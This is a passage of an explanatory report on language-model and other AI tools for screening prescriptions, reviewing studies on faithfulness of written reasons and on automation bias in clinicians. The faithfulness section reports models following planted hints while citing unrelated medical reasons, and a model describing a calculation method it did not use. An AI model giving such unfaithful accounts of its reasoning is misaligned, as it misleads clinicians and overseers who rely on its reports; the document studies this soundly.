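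| How often is the tool right when it is this sure? | Confidence | 90% | Whether the figure holds for patients who have recently been ill |

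## Can a language model's written reasons be taken as its logic?

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a passage, one word or part of a word at a time. Given a patient's record and a prescription, it can write a verdict and a paragraph of reasons in ordinary English, without the second method, such as SHAP, that a classifier needs to produce an explanation. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) see this as an advantage. They expect clinicians to question such tools in plain language, and suggest that models that write out their reasoning reveal the steps behind an output. But a model generates its reasons the same way as any other text, so the written steps may not be the ones that led to the verdict.

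### How a language model screens a prescription

The software first turns the record into text. For the woman on dabigatran, this would be a list of her diagnoses, medicines and blood tests, probably in date order. Developers add instructions about which problems to look for and what form the answer should take. The model then writes its answer.

Many tools retrieve reference material before the model answers. Developers split drug labels and hospital guidelines into short passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar, and adds them to the text that the model reads. The model can then cite a passage in its reasons. Ong and colleagues divided each drug's entry into four sections, including dosing and interactions, and retrieved 50 passages at a time.

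If the model writes "reject" before its reasons, those reasons can't have led to the verdict, because the model hadn't written them yet. If it writes the reasons first, a format called chain of thought, the verdict can depend on them, but it can also depend on something in the record that is missing from the reasons.

### What the main evaluations found

Ong and colleagues built 40 fictional cases from 16 specialties and planted 91 prescribing errors in them, based on ones that pharmacists in Singapore had reported. Six pharmacists each reviewed one set of cases with a language model's advice and another set without it. An answer counted as correct only if it named the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable action and posed no significant risk to the patient.

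With the model, the pharmacists found 61% of the errors, compared with 46% without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which is unsurprising with six pharmacists. With the model, they found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times their rate without it. But their accuracy on dosing errors fell from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing varies between regions and that the model had not learned from a curated, up-to-date source of doses. They also compare the result with earlier research in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists perform worse.

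The model in that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 51% of the errors on its own, and only about a third of the problems it reported were real. Retrieval helped the four weaker models but not this one, which scored 49% with it. Newer models may do better, and results from older ones quickly become outdated. For example, *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* tested GPT-4 and three other models from the same period. Of the drug regimens they wrote for intensive-care patients, 16% to 57% contained a life-threatening recommendation.

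In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, without retrieval on the coded records of 277 real adult patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then judged each output at three levels.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the model flag the patients who had a problem? | 206 of 206 |
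| For those patients, did it identify all the problems correctly? | 121 of 206 |
| For those 121, did it propose the right action? | 71 of 121 |
| Did it leave alone the patients who had no problem? | 59 of 71 |

The output was entirely right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), although the first row alone would make the tool look perfect. Among the 206 patients who needed a change, it was entirely right for 71, or about a third.

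Even these figures probably overstate the model's performance. The clinician saw the model's output while reviewing each record, and so may have missed the same problems the model missed. Normand and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by running the model ten times on each patient. Given how much its verdicts varied between runs, they would have expected it to agree with the clinician on whether there was a problem at most 88% of the time. The observed agreement was 96%. The sample also contained more high-risk patients than an ordinary practice would have. However, the clinician judged that 92% of the model's failures would have caused at most mild harm if someone had followed its advice.

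Other research shows the same gap between detecting a problem and choosing the right response. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (Zitu, Manne and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that models were fairly good at detecting side effects in clinical notes but less reliable at grading them. None of the studies directly tested whether a model recommended the right response, such as a lower dose. In a cluster-randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 of a model's most serious alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The trial found no evidence that the tool changed whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

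### Missing knowledge and misread patients

Normand and colleagues sorted the model's 178 failures by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because of an interaction with a painkiller, without suggesting specialist advice, although the patient's serious condition could relapse |
| Guidelines applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Advised a frail woman of 80 to restart all four of the heart medicines that she had stopped nine months earlier |
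| Misunderstanding of how care works in the UK | 30 | Treated ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplication, although the patient needed both to make up 3.75 mg |
| Factual error | 25 | Took a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate for an opioid |
| Right goal, unsafe way of reaching it | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive before discussing an alternative |

They count only the 25 factual errors as missing knowledge and the other 153 as failures to apply it in context, a ratio of six to one. Some of the 153 could also be missing knowledge. In nine failures classed as overconfidence, the model did not recognise a safety concern, such as a missing folic acid supplement for patients on methotrexate. Another 11 occurred because it was unfamiliar with how the health service operates. If these 20 are counted as missing knowledge, the ratio falls to about three to one. Misread context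 is still the larger problem, and a better drug database would not fix it.

Better instructions may not fix this problem either. The developers told the model that doctors often combine two strengths of a drug to reach a dose, but it still reported such combinations as errors. They also told it to consider whether each issue was current or historical. Yet its most common failure, in 42 patients, was to recommend action without first gathering information. Some of these recommendations relied on old data that the model had not checked against the patient's present state. These patients may have included the woman on dabigatran.

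The set-up was partly to blame. The records contained no free-text notes, the model couldn't ask for missing facts, and the instructions pushed it towards decisive advice so that it wouldn't just tell everyone to consult a doctor.

### Correct, supported and faithful

A written reason can be good or bad in three ways. It is medically correct if its statements are true and apply to this patient. It is supported if the cited source contains the information attributed to it. It is faithful if it describes what produced the verdict. A reason can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two. In the examples below, assume that the woman had no newer blood test and that her clearance really was 25 mL/min.

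| Property | A reason that fails only on this property |
|---|---|
| Medically correct | A tool in an American hospital rejects 75 mg twice daily because the EU label rules out dabigatran below 30 mL/min. The label does say so, and it did decide the verdict, but the US label allows that dose |
| Supported | The limit of 30 mL/min is right and decided the verdict, but the citation leads to a passage about hip replacements |
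| Faithful | The clearance and the label are both right, but the tool rejected the order because an earlier note called dabigatran unsuitable, and it would have done the same for a patient with healthy kidneys |

A pharmacist can check the first two properties by reading the record and the source, but can't check the third this way, because the unfaithful reason in the last row contains nothing false about the patient or the drug.

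### A good reason based on an old blood test

Now suppose that the woman did have a newer blood test after her recovery, and that a European hospital's language model writes this:

> Reject. This 79-year-old woman has an estimated creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min. The EU label rules out dabigatran below 30 mL/min, because the drug builds up in the blood and can cause bleeding. Consider another anticoagulant.

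Her kidneys are stronger than the text describes, since the newer test puts her clearance at about 39 mL/min. The calculation and the limit are right, and the advice would be sensible if the text were right about her kidneys. It contains no date that would make a pharmacist doubt it.

The tool could have produced these sentences in at least three ways. The newer result may never have reached it, in which case the reason is faithful and supported but wrong. The tool may have received both results and used the older one, which is a failure to read the context. Or a pharmacist may have written "hold dabigatran, poor kidneys" in the notes during the patient's illness, and the model based its verdict on that note and then added a clearance value that fit it. The reason would then be unfaithful as well as wrong.

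Each case needs a different fix. The hospital would have to connect the missing laboratory, make the tool select the latest result, or stop old opinions from influencing it. The date of the blood test would help the pharmacist catch the error in all three cases, but it would not show which had occurred.

### How researchers test for faithfulness

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. It does not have to list every internal calculation. Many researchers do not check whether a model's written reasoning meets this standard. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought (a model's written reasoning), a language model classified 14 of the 35 on medical AI as relying on that reasoning to explain how the model worked.

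Because the definition is about causes, researchers test whether written reasons meet it by changing the input and running the model again. They either remove a fact cited in the reasons and check whether the answer changes, or add a hint and check whether it affects the answer and appears in the reasons.

#### Removing the stated reasons

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out the material for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

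The other 90% of the steps may still have influenced the verdict. If the woman on dabigatran had both a low clearance and a second anticoagulant, a tool could rightly reject her prescription for either reason. Removing one reason would leave the verdict unchanged, even though both had counted. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps can only give a lower bound on their influence.

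They also report that removals made wrong answers right at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and treat this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. The evidence is weak because the models got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong at the start, so the rate of corrections is based on very few questions. Overall accuracy also fell slightly after the removals in all three models, and some of the wrong answers might have changed on a rerun with nothing removed.

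Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with 150 exam questions and six models, most of them smaller. The models named the clinical concepts behind each answer, and removing a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time (21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler possibility is that easy questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one leaves the answer unchanged, while an uncertain answer to a hard question may change after any edit. Their results fit this explanation, because the rate of changed answers rose with the difficulty of the question and fell when a model gave the same answer consistently.

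They also found that two models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited, and they warn against treating a second model's agreement as confirmation. The warning is sensible, but 9% probably exaggerates how much the models' reasoning differed. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 14%, which suggests that the measure counted differences in wording as differences in reasoning.

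#### Planting a hint

Afolabi and colleagues got clearer results by adding a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When this hint was wrong, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did, and gave medical reasons instead.

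The researchers also tested a subtler influence by making option B the right answer in all the worked examples the models saw first. This had almost no effect, whereas Barez and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy by up to 36% in earlier research with older models. Some weaknesses may be disappearing. A hint that openly names the answer is also a crude test, because developers train these models to follow what users tell them. Barez and colleagues note Zaman and Srivastava's objection that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is dangerous.

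Hints are a worry in prescription screening because they closely resemble ordinary records. A colleague's note saying "Dabigatran unsuitable" is a hint, and it may be out of date. However, none of these tests used prescriptions. Afolabi and colleagues recommend that future research include inconsistent laboratory results, which are the problem in the dabigatran case. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and identified no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal workings.

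#### The same tests on the dabigatran order

A hospital could try such edits on its own tool before relying on the tool's written reasons. Suppose the tool has only the old blood test, the notes from her illness include doubts about dabigatran, and the tool rejects the order, giving the reason "clearance 25 mL/min, limit 30".

| Change to the record | What should happen if the reason is faithful |
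|---|---|
| Replace the creatinine of 130 with 85 | The tool stops rejecting the order |
| Delete the old note that questions dabigatran | The tool still rejects the order for the same reason |
| Add a note in which a colleague approves dabigatran | The tool still rejects the order, or its reasons mention the note |

Each version of the record needs several runs. When Normand and colleagues repeated their reviews on unchanged records, patients whom the model had first left unflagged stayed unflagged only 63% of the time. If a pharmacist edits the creatinine and runs each version only once, a change from "reject" to "confirm" may be only this random variation.

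### A hybrid that looks up its facts

Developers can also leave less of the work to the language model. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) describes a tool that does this, PharmGraph-Auditor. It draws on a knowledge base that language models extracted from drug documents, following a structure that experts had approved. Tables hold numerical limits, such as a minimum clearance, and a network of linked terms holds relationships, such as which ingredients a drug contains. The knowledge base stores each fact with the sentence it came from.

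The tool checks a prescription in four stages:

1. A language model breaks the task into separate checks, such as dose or contraindications.
2. Fixed rules, not the language model, turn each check into a database query.
3. For numerical limits, the software picks the most specific rule that fits the patient. If it finds no exact match, it falls back on a more general one.
4. A language model writes the report from the selected facts, links each finding to its source text, and lists any patient data that it would have needed but did not have.

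The database queries are meant to enforce exact limits, which Zhu and colleagues argue ordinary retrieval can't do because it relies on similarity of meaning. A passage about dabigatran at a clearance of 30 to 50 mL/min reads much like one about a clearance below 30, but a database query can separate 25 from 35 without error.

The test covered 100 real inpatient records, with five kinds of check for each. A senior pharmacist using the knowledge base found 37 problems, which served as the right answers. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

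| Method | Problems found, out of 37 | False alarms | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 | 74% | 70% |
| The hospital's older rule-based system | 25 | 23 | 52% | 68% |
| The same pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 | 100% | 46% |

The hybrid found only one more problem than the old system, so its main advantage was fewer false alarms. But it found most of the problems in special populations, such as patients with poor kidney function, where the old system found none. Some of its false alarms came from applying drug documents too literally. For example, it flagged saline because the package leaflet does not list flushing a drip line as a use.

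The comparison favours the new tool, because the pharmacist who set the right answers had used the tool's own knowledge base. Both could easily have missed a problem that was missing from that base. In a second test, on more than 1,000 artificial prescriptions, F1 was 0.86 for the full tool, 0.66 for a language model that read the whole drug leaflet, and 0.45 for one without any reference material. Looking up the leaflet was bound to help in this test, because another language model had written the errors by contradicting the same kind of leaflet. This limits how far the results support retrieval, though they look much stronger than what Ong and colleagues found.

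Traceability does more to show where a fact came from than to ensure it is correct. When Zhu and colleagues compared the extracted facts with an expert's, between 12% and 18% of the tool's entries were wrong, depending on the language model. Each entry comes with its source sentence, so a pharmacist can catch a misread limit. The log also records which query ran and which rule it returned, so the account of that part of the process is faithful by design. But a language model still chooses the checks and writes the findings, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether those findings depend on the evidence they cite.

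For the woman on dabigatran, the tool could retrieve the right limit and link it to the right sentence in the EU label. If her creatinine were missing, the tool should report the gap. But the paper describes no check on the age of a result, so the tool could reject her prescription based on an outdated creatinine and still give fully traceable reasons.

### Is a checkable justification enough?

One could reply that clinicians only need a tool's reasons to be correct and supported, not faithful to how the tool reached its answer. When a pharmacist telephones a doctor about dabigatran, the doctor doesn't ask how the pharmacist arrived at the concern. The doctor checks the creatinine and the label, and changes the prescription if both support the pharmacist. Similarly, Zitu and colleagues recommend outputs with citations that a pharmacist can review. Even Barez and colleagues would keep written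 reasoning for communication and monitoring, and consider some unfaithful accounts useful once somebody has validated them.

The reply is convincing when a rejection is based on one rule. If the woman's clearance really were 25 mL/min, a European pharmacist should stop the dabigatran, even if the tool had copied an old note. The justification is enough because the pharmacist has verified everything the decision requires.

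Checking the stated reasons is less useful when the tool has left something out, because a pharmacist can only check what is on the screen. For 28 patients in the NHS study, every problem the model reported was real, but the clinician found others it had missed. A pharmacist who verified each stated reason for those patients would have found no fault. Omissions are even harder to catch when the tool approves a prescription. "The dose suits her age and her kidneys" may be true and well sourced even though the tool has missed a second anticoagulant, and the pharmacist would have to repeat the whole screening to discover that.

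Hidden shortcuts cause a different problem, because a model's justification can look sound as long as the shortcut works. Barez and colleagues describe research that examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size, but when asked, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Both the sum and the method it described were correct. Similarly, a screening tool might reject dabigatran whenever an earlier note questions it. Most such notes are right, so the tool's stated reasons would usually hold up when checked, and pharmacists would learn to trust them. The tool could then confirm dabigatran for a patient with failing kidneys because nobody had written a note questioning it.

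The last difficulty is predicting the tool's next error. A pharmacist who knows that the tool used the older of two blood tests can expect the same mistake with anyone who has recently been ill, and can check those patients' test dates first. But if the cause was the note from the patient's illness, the next mistake will come from another outdated opinion in somebody's record, and checking test dates will not prevent it. The tool would give the same written reason in both cases, so the pharmacist could not tell from it which patients to check first.

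## Do explanations help clinicians catch the tool's mistakes?

To test whether an explanation helps clinicians catch the tool's mistakes, researchers have to include some wrong verdicts on purpose and compare decisions made with and without the explanation, separately for right and wrong verdicts. Few studies do all of this. Many report only how often clinicians agreed with the tool or how much they said they trusted it.

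Agreement with the tool is a poor measure of whether explanations help pharmacists catch its mistakes. Suppose pharmacists receive 100 verdicts without explanations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and then a comparable 100 with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
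| Verdicts accepted in total | 70 | 86 |
| Correct decisions in total | 70 | 78 |

The pharmacists agree with the tool more often. They make more correct decisions because they accept 12 more of its right verdicts, but they also accept four more of its mistakes. Whether this is better overall depends on how much each decision matters to the patient. The 12 right verdicts might concern minor problems, while one of the four mistakes could be the rejection that leaves the woman on dabigatran without protection against stroke.

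Reported trust is weaker evidence still, because it doesn't measure decisions at all.

### Automation bias in electronic prescribing

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. It leads to omission errors, where the clinician misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, and commission errors, where the clinician follows a flag that is wrong. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested for both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017).

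In one study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The system gave no alerts for three patients, correctly flagged the dangerous medicine for another three, and for the last three missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one.

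| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students had the means to avoid these errors. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which every alert linked to. Each alert also gave a reason, first a general warning about the type of error and then the details. The false alerts included these explanations too, and the students followed them almost two-thirds of the time. Since every alert came with an explanation, the experiment can't show whether the students would have been more sceptical of alerts without one.

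Students who overrode a false alert often referred to the drug information, for example noting that it listed no such interaction. So checking worked for at least some of the students who did it. Lyell and colleagues also cite laboratory research outside medicine in which people opened all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

Explaining flags does not prevent omission errors, because the tool has raised no flag to explain. The 77.8% figure may overstate the effect of a missing alert, since the false alert about another medicine could have distracted the students.

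The results also allow a rough estimate of how sensitive a tool must be before it does more good than harm. If it flags a share s of the dangerous medicines, the students would miss about

8.3% × s + 77.8% × (1 − s)

of them. This equals the 49.1% that they missed without any alerts when s is about 41%. Below that sensitivity, they would miss fewer errors with the tool switched off. The Strasbourg classifier, with a sensitivity of 46%, would barely help them. The estimate ignores false alarms and assumes that the students would behave the same way however often the tool was wrong. It also applies to beginners, because the students were 24 years old on average and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. An experienced pharmacist misses fewer errors unaided, and so might need a better tool before it helped.

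Lyell and colleagues expected longer medicine lists and interruptions to worsen automation bias, but neither did. The students missed nearly half of the errors even with short lists and no alerts, so the easier cases may already have been too hard for the study to detect a difference.

### Choosing an antidepressant with four kinds of explanation

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) varied the explanations given with recommendations. The researchers recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, and asked each to choose a drug in 17 scenarios built from five invented patients. Five scenarios came without advice, and the other 12 came with a recommendation that the researchers had written to look like a machine-learning model's output. A third of these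 recommendations were wrong.

Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient: 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 1 for the best. A clinician received the score of the drug that he or she chose. The recommendation came with one of four things:

- no explanation;
- a placebo explanation, which stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes;
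- a feature-based explanation, which listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction;
- a heuristic explanation, which gave prescribing rules written by experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| | Mean score with right advice | Mean score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
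| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any advice, the clinicians scored 0.357. Wrong advice with a feature-based explanation lowered the score to 0.262, a statistically significant drop. But this score was not significantly different from the 0.298 for wrong advice without an explanation, so we can't conclude that the explanation made the wrong advice more harmful. No type of explanation showed a clear protective effect.

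The clinicians also made little use of correct advice. If they had always followed it, they would have scored 1, but they averaged 0.384, hardly better than without advice. Most of the lost points therefore came from under-reliance, and explanations did not reduce that either. The scoring may explain part of this. The clinicians' average without advice was below the score for a "fair" choice, which suggests that ordinary prescribers disagreed with the five specialists, all from the northeastern United States, about what makes a good antidepressant choice.

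The clinicians also could not learn how reliable the tool was, because the researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model. In a hospital, a pharmacist sees the same tool every day and forms an opinion of it.

Clinicians' self-reports did not match their behavior. They were about equally confident in their decisions whether the tool's advice was right, wrong or absent, so those it misled gave little sign of noticing. Clinicians who knew the most about machine learning rated the advice as more useful than others did, yet they chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about machine learning.

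### Doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mismatch among doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each set doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients. They saw the patient's data alone, or with the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation and a ranking of the inputs that had mattered most.

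| Average shift from the doses chosen without extra information | Fluid (mL/hour) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI advice significantly changed the doctors' doses, but adding an explanation had no further measurable effect. The doctors took about 80 seconds per patient with or without an explanation. On average, they rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict whether they followed the explained advice. Some commented that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanations had no measurable effect, including that the recommendation alone had already persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

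This experiment measured only the advice's influence on clinicians. Nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis, so the researchers could not classify the advice as right or wrong.

A later study by the same group, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), avoided the problem by using doses that were clearly dangerous. In a mock intensive-care room, 38 doctors each examined six simulated patients, chose doses, and then saw an AI recommendation, which was unsafe for two of the six. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations because it also counts cases where doctors did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion.

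This is a much higher catch rate than the medical students achieved, but the explanations probably weren't the reason. The screen offered four types of explanation, and eye-tracking data from half of the doctors showed that they looked more at a recommendation when it was unsafe, but no more at the explanations. They didn't go back to the chart or the monitor either. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses from the recommendation alone. Those doses were deliberately extreme, and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. A rejection of dabigatran based on a three-week-old creatinine result would be less obvious.

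Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who planned 100 mL of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 200 and settled on 150 would have an influence of 0.5. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor may therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move his or her own prescription towards it. A pharmacist could similarly overrule a "reject" but lower the dose a little, just in case.

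### A clinical sentence instead of a chart

The explanations in these experiments were mostly charts or lists. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested whether ordinary clinical language works better. Clinicians made decisions with the tool's result alone, with a SHAP chart added, and with both the chart and a clinical interpretation added. The researchers used the same kind of influence measure as Festor and colleagues, from 0 if a clinician ignored the advice to 1 if they adopted it fully. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical interpretation.

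| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The most senior group changed the most. They were the hardest to persuade when shown the result alone, but with the clinical interpretation they gave the advice about as much weight as the trainees did. This is a benefit when the advice is good, because experienced clinicians otherwise discard a lot of it, but when the advice is wrong, it removes some of the resistance that would have protected the patient. Trust, satisfaction and usability rose together with acceptance, but none of these measures can show whether the clinicians were accepting good advice or wrong advice.

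For the dabigatran order, the chart might show "renal function 0.50, age 0.15", and the clinical sentence might read "her kidneys clear 25 mL/min, below the limit of 30". Most pharmacists would find the sentence more convincing, though it is just as wrong as the chart about her current kidney function.

### Thirty pharmacists and a display of uncertainty

The only experiments cited here with practising pharmacists tested a tool, built by researchers at the University of Michigan, that helps check whether the pills in a filled bottle are the ones on the label. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the filled bottle with a reference picture. They did not judge whether a drug suited a patient, so the task belongs to what the Alberta College of Pharmacy calls accuracy, not to prescription screening.

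In Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, 30 pharmacists each checked 100 bottles without help and 100 with help from an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned half of the pharmacists to see four check marks, which showed whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions by the model. A wide spread, rather than a single tall peak, meant that the prediction was uncertain.

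The tool gave the right advice for 82 of the 100 bottles. Its normal accuracy is above 98%, but the researchers included extra mistakes to see how the pharmacists would respond.

| Share of correct decisions | No help | Check marks | Check marks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool rightly rejected a wrong pill (22 bottles) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Tool rightly approved a correct pill (60 bottles) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
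| Tool wrongly approved a wrong pill (2 bottles) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tool wrongly rejected a correct pill (16 bottles) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The pharmacists working without help checked different bottles and saw no advice, so their rate for wrong pills appears twice, as does their rate for correct ones.)

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from advice to approve a wrong pill. They have very little evidence for this, because each group of 15 pharmacists saw only two such bottles. Each percentage therefore describes 30 decisions, and the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is only two correct decisions, 25 against 23. The evidence is better for wrong advice to reject a pill, where each group made 240 decisions and the pharmacists with the histogram got about 12 more right.

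Pharmacists who saw the histogram were also more likely to reject correct pills that the tool had rightly approved. They rejected about one bottle in 17, compared with fewer than one in 100 for those who saw only the check marks. Correct pills with correct advice were the most common case, so the histogram group made slightly fewer correct decisions overall (93.1% against 94.2%). Both groups did better than pharmacists without help (91.3%). A pharmacy might accept extra double-checks if the histogram meant fewer wrong pills, but it would need a larger trial to find out whether it does.

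Two other papers appear to describe the same experiment. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) found that the pharmacists with the histogram trusted the tool more by the end, although they had made slightly fewer correct decisions. Their trust fell more sharply when the tool approved a wrong pill, which was appropriate, but it also fell when the tool correctly rejected one. The pharmacists learned after each bottle whether their decision had been right, which would have helped them judge the tool. Pharmacists who screen prescriptions rarely get such prompt feedback, and many never find out whether a patient had a bleed.

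*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tracked where the pharmacists looked. When the advice was wrong, they looked at the two photographs for longer, unlike the intensive-care doctors, who did not return to the chart. This may be because a second look took little effort, as the photographs were on the same screen. Tsai and colleagues also found that the histogram made pharmacists look at the photographs for longer, which is hard to reconcile with Lester and colleagues' finding that the pharmacists decided faster.

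### Written reasons from language models

Fluent reasons could be more persuasive than a chart, and the newest evidence supports this for laypeople but not for doctors. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Primary-care physicians and people without medical training diagnosed skin lesions from pictures. They saw an AI prediction alone, a prediction with reasons written by a language model, or example pictures of similar conditions.

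Written reasons strengthened the effect of the advice on laypeople, whether the advice was right or wrong. They brought the largest improvement in accuracy, 13.4%, when the advice was right. Wrong advice reduced accuracy by 21.1% with the reasons and by 14.6% without them. Participants also became more confident in wrong answers.

The physicians were harder to sway. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written reasons and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when they had the reasons, their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. This could matter for pharmacists, who can telephone the doctor when they know they are unsure. These figures don't show how the physicians did specifically when the prediction was wrong, so they don't settle whether explanations help clinicians catch a tool's mistakes.

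Other evidence suggests that medical training only partly protects clinicians from a tool's mistakes. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. The pharmacists in the Singapore study by Ong and colleagues also did worse on dosing errors with a language model's advice, although with only six of them that could be chance. Neither finding separates the effect of the written reasons from the effect of the verdict.

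### Can the clinician check the explanation?

A plausible account of these results is that explanations make clinicians more likely to accept the tool's verdicts, right or wrong, unless the explanations contain something the clinician can check independently of the tool. The laypeople in the skin experiment behaved this way. Most of them could not judge a statement about the border of a mole, so the reasons could only make the tool's answer sound more convincing. Jacobs and colleagues also cite Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) for the point that explanations can increase trust and lead to over-reliance.

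The pharmacists matching pills, by contrast, could check each check mark against the photograph, since anyone can see whether a pill is round. This may be why they resisted wrong advice most of the time, even without the histogram.

But explanations do not always raise acceptance. In intensive care, adding a ranking of inputs to the recommendation did not shift doses any further than the recommendation alone. In the antidepressant experiment, there is no sign that the placebo explanation, which gave no real information, made clinicians follow the advice more. By contrast, in an experiment outside medicine cited by Nagendran and colleagues, both good and poor explanations increased the influence of advice. Clinicians may ignore an explanation that is empty or seems implausible.

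The medical students in Lyell's study could check every alert against a trusted drug reference, and the researchers had told them to do so, but they still followed most of the false alerts. A check has to be quick as well as possible, and the clinician has to see a reason to make it. Researchers have tried to force people to check by making them decide before they see the advice, but doctors in the intensive-care simulation did this and the advice still influenced their doses.

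To be useful, a check must also tend to fail when the tool's verdict is wrong. A feature-based explanation usually lists facts about the patient that are true even when the verdict is wrong. The pharmacist can confirm that the woman is 79 and that her record contains a creatinine of 130 µmol/L without learning anything about whether the rejection is right.

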